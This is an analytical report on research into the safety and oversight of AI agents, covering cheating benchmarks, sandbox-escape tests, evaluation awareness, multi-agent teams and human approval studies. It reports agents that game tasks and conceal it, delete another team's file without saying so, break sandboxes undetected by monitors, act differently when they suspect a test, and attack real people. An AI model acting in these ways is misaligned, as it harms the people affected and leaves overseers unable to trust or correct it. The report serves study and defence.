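Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behaviour that researchers call reward hacking and that is closely related to specification gaming. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model attempts 25 scenarios across 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

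A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models listed, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. The two worst were xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%.

Only the large differences between models are convincing. The 95% range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be due to chance. A deployer could reasonably use the list to avoid the models at the bottom, but not to choose between the second and the fifth.

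Gray Swan keeps the test tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also stops outsiders from judging whether a task was fair. The company pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

UK AISI found a much narrower spread in July 2026, when it ran each of five leading models 475 times on cyber security tasks. All five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The models and tasks differed from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of scores do not contradict each other, but they show that a cheating rate is hard to interpret without a description of the tasks.

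To decide what counts as cheating, testers usually rely on human inspectors or another AI model. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that both can be unreliable and instead plants known shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can detect automatically when an agent takes one. A finance team could do the same by giving the invoice agent a test ledger in which it has permission to change due dates, asking it to reduce the number of overdue invoices, and checking whether any dates have changed. The method reliably counts uses of the shortcuts that testers thought of, but an agent might find others.

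### Claude Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox

Two tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026, appear to give very different results. In one, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and it used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

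UK AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. In the least protected version of the sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64% of all Mythos 5.2's runs. If it refused equally often in the least protected version, about 16% of its runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. UK AISI was testing a pre-release model with its safeguards switched off.

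Anthropic measured what the model tends to do, while UK AISI measured what it can do when instructed. A deployer needs Anthropic's figure for normal operation and UK AISI's for when an attacker hijacks the agent. Both tests used weak sandboxes, so neither result estimates how often an agent would escape a well-configured one.

### When a model suspects a test

The low rate in Anthropic's test is harder to interpret because Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

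Anthropic has acknowledged that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test but misbehaves in 25% of cases when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the testers will record a misbehaviour rate of 0.04 × 25%, or 1%. In everyday work, where it might rarely be suspicious, the rate could be close to 25%.

The testers could count only the runs in which the model expressed no suspicion, but that would leave 40 out of 1,000. If all 40 were clean, they would establish only that the rate was below about 7%. The testers might also misclassify some of these runs, because a model can suspect a test without saying so in writing. Models have become better at difficult thinking without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that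 would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

The 96% figure makes a good test result less informative, but it is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves badly when it doesn't suspect a test. A model with good habits would behave the same way whether or not it suspected one.

Models can also behave worse when they think they are being tested. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a UK AISI cyber security test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Järviniemi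 and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

A finance team can make a test harder for its agent to recognise by slipping its own forged invoices into the normal stream of supplier emails and setting the payment tool to hold those payments. The forgery itself would then be almost the only clue that the agent was being tested. Researchers who study more dangerous behaviour have less freedom to do this, because a fully realistic setting could put real people at risk.

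### Nine agents instead of one

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

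No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget allowed treatment for only 14, so a program that kept to the budget would miss at least half of the cases. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

In each team, a project manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a programmer agent. Each arrangement was run about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The gap was not always larger for more capable models, since Mythos Preview had the smallest of the five on a different task. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one agent alone.

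Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group do less because the problem seems to be someone else's. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program and how the agents reacted to harmful results. Agents in teams checked less often for failures of the whole system. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to others. Each agent mostly kept to its assigned part, which a developer would want in other circumstances.

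Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work. Reviews that focused on safety did not close the gap in the sepsis task either. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, then gave responsibility for meeting them to one programmer, who could change any file.

All five models in the study came from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. The study also used the single agent's choice as the standard for good behaviour, although a team that kept to the budget was following its instructions too. The results therefore show a change in priorities, not how often teams make plain mistakes. Still, the mechanism could easily affect a company that splits its invoice agent in two. The reading agent might leave the account check to the paying agent, which might assume the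 check had already been done. The company could explicitly assign the check to one of them or, better, to ordinary code.

Cheating can also spread within a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six models. The agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before they could see anyone else's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

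The 33% is probably higher than a company would see in practice, because the instructions gave agents a reason to focus only on passing the tests. The comparisons between groups are more informative. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Failures that spread this way are not independent, so large numbers of runs provide weaker evidence. The results also suggest that a company should remove a rejected cheat from its agents' shared records instead of only marking it as rejected.

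### Repeated runs and rival benchmarks

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose agent A processes any given invoice correctly 90% of the time, while agent B always succeeds on 90% of invoices and always fails on the rest. If a tester runs every invoice five times, A will get all five runs right on about 59% of the invoices (0.9⁵), and B will do so on 90%. B is much easier to manage, because the finance team can find out which invoices it fails on and send those to a clerk, whereas A could fail on any invoice.

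Testers can distinguish a specific weakness from an occasional lapse only if they repeat each task and publish the results for each one. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's average attack success rate of 5.83% corresponds to 42 successful attacks. These could all have come from as few as five scenarios in which the attack worked nearly every time, or from 42 scenarios in which it worked once. OpenAI could fix five specific weaknesses more easily than an occasional lapse that might happen in any scenario.

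In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) examined whether different tests agree on which models are safest, as a buyer might hope. They catalogued 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and ran 12 models on four of them, which together covered harmful requests from users, prompt injection and misaligned goals.

They measured agreement with a statistic called Kendall's W. It starts by adding up each model's ranks across the benchmarks. If the benchmarks agree, some models will have very low totals and others very high ones. If they disagree, the totals will be similar. With m benchmarks and n models, and S as the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total,

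W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 when every benchmark gives the same ranking and 0 when all the rank totals are equal. Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than expected by chance. This corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of rankings. Random rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time (p = 0.94).

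Four benchmarks are a small sample, and they can disagree without any of them being wrong, because a model that refuses to help criminals may still be easy to deceive with a forged email. Gray Swan's results show a similar pattern. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection but cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, a difference that a single safety score would hide. The finance team should choose a model for its invoice agent mainly for its resistance to prompt injection, and then test it with forged invoices.

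The team still couldn't answer all of its questions with existing benchmarks. Li and colleagues found that most benchmarks use restricted, artificial environments and focus more on outside pressure, such as attacks, than on problems that arise within the agent. They also cite evidence that models' refusal rates can shift by 30–70% once the text they are processing exceeds 100,000 tokens, or word fragments. An agent that processes invoices all day could reach that length, so a short test may not match its operational profile.

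The lack of benchmarks for attacks through memory is a serious gap, because such attacks can work very well. In one experiment Chu cites, 98.2% of attempts to plant false entries in an agent's memory succeeded. A finance team that wants to know how its invoice agent will behave in its third month may have to run its own three-month test.

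## Experiments on people who review agents' actions

The EU AI Act, the six security agencies and Singapore's framework all rely on people to notice and stop an agent's harmful actions. In experiments so far, people have done this badly when answering a long series of approval prompts, and better when making a few decisions whose consequences they understood.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

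Psychologists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested a similar idea with a navigation task that an expert system could partly or fully take over. People who had left the work to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to make decisions once it failed.

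Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with a simulated flight task and a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events it failed to flag and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

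Approval fatigue has a different cause from automation bias. Anthropic says that after many approval prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A clerk with automation bias reads the account number but trusts that the agent has checked it, while a fatigued clerk doesn't read the number at all. Sending fewer prompts might help the fatigued clerk, but the clerk with automation bias needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

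Some of this inattention is reasonable. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read properly, a reviewer spends more than five hours reading for every dangerous prompt. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed a person who checked an AI system's work at first, then stopped after deciding it was doing a good job.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic measured how well people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran even if they did.

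The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's action classifier blocked 937 of the same set, or 89.0%. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

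A company that used both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, which raises detection from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so some commands seem to be hard for both people and models.

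Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's detection rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, although testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, which would exaggerate it. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

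### How much the comparison proves

The testers were not protecting their own systems, so a wrong approval did not harm them. People may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and built the classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The choice of commands may also have favoured the classifier, whose rules target clearly dangerous actions. The classifier did far worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, on cases where the limits of the agent's authority were ambiguous. Nobody has shown how the testers would have done on those cases.

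Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, and this false-alarm rate is the most important missing figure. A tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would catch about 14% of dangerous commands without reading any of them. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in real work, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. That would show some judgement, but they still missed most of the dangerous commands.

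Anthropic has published the classifier's false-alarm rate from a separate test, in which an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. At that rate, if an agent made 10,000 calls a month, ten of them dangerous, the classifier would block about 40 harmless calls and nine dangerous ones. Most blocks would be mistakes, but they would cause little disruption because the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

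These limits are unlikely to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points for people who answer routine prompts. They matter more for someone who reads every command carefully, a kind of reviewer the study did not isolate. Anthropic has acknowledged that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for such a person.

### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people approve prompts by reflex and examine plans more closely.

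Neither rate measures how often people catch actions they should refuse. If only one prompt in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A user might also reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different design. The figures still suggest that people treat a plan as a real decision, which makes it a better place to ask for their judgement.

Anthropic also compared manual approval sessions with auto mode sessions, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

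This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, where more harm would occur under any system. The comparison also can't show which mode is safer overall without knowing how often the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse.

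### Prompts that people can understand

A person can read a prompt carefully and still not know what it permits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Users had allowed the agent to act without asking in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

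People did much better in an experiment that described each action in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

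People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones. They were about ten times as likely to block an unnecessary action as a necessary one, which shows that they could often tell the two apart.

This doesn't mean ordinary people are four times as vigilant as Anthropic's testers, because Yan's participants had good reason to stay alert. They made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions were unnecessary. They also had to judge whether they wanted an action, which is easier than recognising a destructive command. Only 12% refused a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused a public post revealing that the user was travelling.

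Reducing the number of prompts did not improve people's decisions. In a second group, a model approved eight of the actions and left ten to the person, including all seven unnecessary ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the unnecessary actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant later asked about unnecessary actions, they approved two-thirds of them. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of the unnecessary actions, although it received seven fewer prompts on average than the people who reviewed every action.

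Recruitment for the third group continued after the others had closed, so assignment was not fully random. The experiment still gives reason not to assume that reviewers will pay more attention to prompts when there are fewer of them. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unnecessary actions they covered, without anyone having to notice those actions.

### Reviewing plans

If an agent presents a plan, its user can object before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including payments and travel bookings. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

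Editing helped with one badly flawed plan, which combined two actions in a single step and caused the agent to miss a transaction. The agent never completed that task correctly with the original plan, but succeeded in 10–13% of cases when people could edit it. But editing made good plans worse, and average quality across the six tasks fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale.

People also trusted plausible plans too readily. In the three tasks with flawed plans, at most 27% of people in any group had trust that matched the plan's quality. Correcting actions clearly helped in only one task, where the agent often chose a trip that did not fit the user's request. Corrections raised the success rate in that task from about 5% to 23%.

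Plans did better in a more recent experiment. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites in four different ways. Agents took problematic actions less often when supervision centred on a plan. But plan-based supervision did not bring an equally strong improvement in how people corrected problematic actions once they were visible.

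The two experiments' results are compatible if a plan is useful mainly for deciding what the agent should do. A finance team could see from a plan that the agent is going to pay invoices from last year, or contact suppliers it should leave alone. But the plan would not contain the forged account number the agent reads an hour later.

### Reviewing finished work

Many people let an agent finish and then check the result. Dissanayake and colleagues studied this with 36 people who completed programming tasks using a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a stated requirement. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

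Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. They did some further checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35, and in five of those they failed to recognise it.

One program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. Similarly, when a clerk reviews an invoice, checking the total takes effort and looks diligent but can't reveal a false bank account.

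Feedback seemed to help. After people saw the results of their first three solutions, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from just six people.

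A clearer summary of an agent's work may not help people find errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people judged whether an agent's answers were correct, sometimes with this interface and sometimes with an ordinary record of the agent's steps. Their accuracy was 77.1% with the interface and 72.9% with the ordinary record, a difference of two answers out of 48.

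The published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain came entirely from people no longer rejecting right answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The interface marked requirements as complete whenever the agent had recorded them as complete, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these green ticks contributed to the false confidence. In an earlier test, people had often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

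### Which kinds of review the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest against using a stream of routine approval prompts as the main protection. Having a person click through prompts that a classifier also reviews seems to add very little. A firm rule, such as a bar on payments to unconfirmed accounts, works as well on the five-hundredth invoice as on the first.

The evidence for human review is stronger where the decision depends on what someone wants. People can say whether an assistant should post publicly about their travels and correct a plan that misunderstands the task. Requests for review should be rare and describe the consequence in plain words. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewers' attention to argue that a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five, though Yan's results suggest that making requests rare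 is not enough on its own.

Finished work is worth reviewing when a mistake can still be reversed and the reviewer has a specific test to apply. For a large payment, the clerk could compare the account number with a record that the agent cannot change, then telephone the supplier if the two differ. This check does not rely on the agent's explanation, and it covers the one detail that a forger has to alter.

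None of these experiments tested a trained clerk who handles a few large payments a day and answers for the losses. Such a clerk may do much better than Anthropic's testers. A company could measure this by planting forgeries, as it would to test the agent, and recording how many the clerk refuses and how many genuine payments the clerk refuses by mistake. Twenty forgeries would give only a rough estimate. If the clerk caught 18, the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

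## Records of deployed agents

Experiments show how agents and their reviewers behave in situations that researchers set up. To study deployed agents, researchers have read developers' published documents, analysed developers' usage data, and scanned the internet for servers that supply agents with tools.

### What developers disclose about 30 agents

Staufer and colleagues released their index in February 2026 to record what the developers of prominent agents tell the public. They started with 95 candidates and kept those that met three conditions:

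- The agent had the four properties described earlier, such as autonomy and generality.
- The agent or its developer was important enough. At least 10,000 web searches, a developer worth $1 billion or a developer's membership of certain industry safety initiatives would do.
- Anyone could obtain the agent, set it up without programming skills and use it for general tasks.

Of the 30 agents that met the index's conditions, 12 are chat assistants with tools, 5 operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The last condition excludes agents that do a single job, so a ready-made invoice agent would not be included. A finance team could still build one on a listed platform such as Microsoft Copilot Studio.

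Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 entries in all. They divided the work by field rather than by agent, so the same people judged sandboxing, for example, for all 30 agents. At least one colleague reviewed each entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments. The team used public information and did not test how the agents behaved.

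Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety. Of the 240 entries in those fields, 135 (56%) had no public information, compared with about 8% of the entries in other fields.

| Public information about | Agents with it | Agents without it |
|---|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 | 10 |
| Sandboxing | 9 | 21 |
| Testing by outsiders | 7 | 23 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 | 25 |
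| A system card that covers the agent itself | 4 | 26 |

A system card is a developer's report on a system's tests and risks. Most developers that publish one describe only the model, so readers learn little about what the agent might do with its tools and memory. Even a count of four agents with their own card is generous, because Staufer and colleagues' entry for Claude Code relies on a section of the card for the model Claude Opus 4.5, and elsewhere they credit only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with a dedicated card.

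Disclosure was not much better for agents with the highest levels of autonomy, where it mattered most. AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a page on the project's website, counts 13 such agents, and developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent for only four of them. Perplexity's Comet browser works without asking for approval after a user gives it a task, and the researchers found no safety evaluation, outside testing or sandboxing for it.

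The business platforms had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Seven of the 13 platforms describe safeguards that a customer can add but no sandboxing. A finance team that built its invoice agent on one of these seven would have to ask the seller what isolates the agent, or arrange the isolation itself.

### Missing disclosure and missing practice

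Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. A developer with a "None found" entry may therefore have done work that it did not make public. HubSpot, which sells a platform for building business agents, hired a security firm to try to break into its product, but has published neither the method nor the results.

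If a developer hasn't announced an outside test of its agent, that is some evidence that there wasn't one. Suppose half of all developers have an outsider test their agent, and 60% of those announce it. Out of 100 developers, 30 would announce a test, 20 would have one without announcing it, and 50 would have none. Of the 70 developers with no announcement, 20 had their agent tested, so a buyer who finds no announcement should lower the chance of a test from 50% to 29%. The size of the drop depends on how readily developers announce outside tests, which nobody has measured.

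The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a press release about the index, slightly overstates the case by describing developers as "withholding" evidence of their safety practices, since some may have no such evidence. Similarly, only one of the five agents from Chinese companies was found to have a documented safety framework. Two native Mandarin speakers checked that result, but the companies may have unpublished frameworks.

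Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. That shows Anthropic describes its controls, but it does not show that they work.

The difference between a test the seller keeps secret and one that never happened matters less to a finance director than to a researcher, because the director can rely on neither. However, the director can ask to see the results in confidence before signing a contract, and a refusal would be more informative than the absence of results on the seller's website.

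The index describes agents as they were on 31 December 2025, and no later edition has appeared. Some entries are out of date. For example, the entry for Claude Code describes an agent that asks before it runs commands or edits files, but this stopped being the default for most plans in August 2026.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a newer and much narrower audit, examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about monitoring their models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It found one clear advance in OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first ordinary model release in which a developer reported how much a monitor improves when it can read the model's reasoning. The audit recommends that evaluators repeat the exercise from inside the companies or through an independent verification body, because public documents cannot establish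 what a developer actually does.

### A million tool calls

Developers can see much more than they publish. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built on Claude. To protect customers' privacy, Claude, rather than a person, read each call and the instructions and conversation that led to it, then labeled the call.

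According to those labels, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person was involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% had an irreversible effect, such as sending an email to a customer.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked a set of labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person's involvement when there was none. Text from a human can appear in an agent's records without anyone supervising the agent. The invoice agent's records, for example, would contain many emails from suppliers' clerks.

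The 80% figure for safeguards could be too low, because Claude could not see controls outside the conversation, such as a bank's daily limit on payments. It could also be too high, because an approval prompt counts as a safeguard even if nobody reads it, and the paid testers in Anthropic's later experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The figure therefore doesn't show how much harm safeguards prevent, only how common they are.

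People were also less involved in harder work. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and found a person involved in 87% of those for the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and 67% of those for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

### Why 0.8% can be a large number

At a rate of 0.8%, a million tool calls include 8,000 irreversible actions. If people were involved in these as often as in other calls, about 2,160 happened with no person involved. Anthropic did not publish the actual figure, and customers may well supervise irreversible actions more closely than other calls.

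Labelling errors can greatly distort a share this small. If Claude wrongly marked 0.5% of the reversible calls as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 would be mistakes. If it made no mistakes of that kind but missed half of the irreversible calls, the true number would be 16,000.

The share of irreversible actions also depends on what is counted. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so an agent that makes hundreds of small edits to a program counts far more than one that makes a single payment. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. At a rate of 0.8%, a task of 100 calls would include 0.8 irreversible actions on average, so a typical long task might contain one. The invoice agent makes three calls per invoice, and one of them is a payment that the company may be unable to recover. A third of its calls, about 2,000 a month, could therefore be irreversible.

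Anthropic could not tell which of the agents' actions were real. Its riskiest groups of calls included planting hidden code to steal access keys, and the company believes many of these came from security tests. It also could not tell whether the financial trades that some agents ordered went through. Because it could not reliably link one call to the next, it could not see harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps.

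All of this evidence comes from customers of one company, Anthropic, in late 2025 and early 2026. Agents that run on other models may have different safeguards, and Anthropic had an interest in reassuring results. But it published the weaknesses of its labels, which made most of these criticisms possible.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

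Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This would be a sensible change, because people handle long runs of approval prompts poorly. The data also fit other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from typical beginners from the start.

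Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than stopping a dangerous action. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data do not show how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented, or how many the users missed.

A person who supervises an agent by watching it has to keep watching for as long as each turn lasts. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is easy enough to follow, but the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

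### Newer studies of use

Later studies show people handing more work to agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. In these sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Some harms come from how an agent does a task, as when it reduces the number of overdue invoices by changing their due dates. People mostly leave such decisions to the agent.

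The study excluded sessions in which no person took part, so it provides the least information about the least supervised agents. Anthropic describes the excluded sessions as a substantial share of activity. They would include the sessions of an invoice agent that starts work whenever an email arrives.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to report that weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. More than 10% of users had at least three agents running at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who handed over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. All six researchers work for OpenAI, two of them as contractors. They set out to measure adoption, not safety, but the figures are relevant to oversight because someone running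 three agents at once has less attention for each.

Outside researchers have begun to use this kind of data to study their own questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a trial in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not block a finding for being inconvenient.

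The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. This is compatible with the figure of 0.8% of tool calls, because a conversation can contain many calls and work can affect other people and still be reversible. The Stanford figure also includes requests for legal and financial guidance, where Claude may take no action. A company could make agents look safe by quoting only the 0.8% figure, or dangerous by quoting only the Stanford one.

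The outside researchers still depended on Claude's labels and saw only categories and percentages. They tested their questions on a public set of conversations, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Anthropic's data. Such errors are hard to find when nobody can read the conversations.

*SWE-chat* (2026) avoids this problem by publishing real sessions between programmers and coding agents, so anyone can check a label against the transcript. By September 2026 it covered 707 software projects. It records when a user corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong setting for an animation despite repeated corrections. But programmers who share their sessions may not be typical, and a company is unlikely to publish the records of an agent that handles its payments.

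### Scans of the servers that agents use

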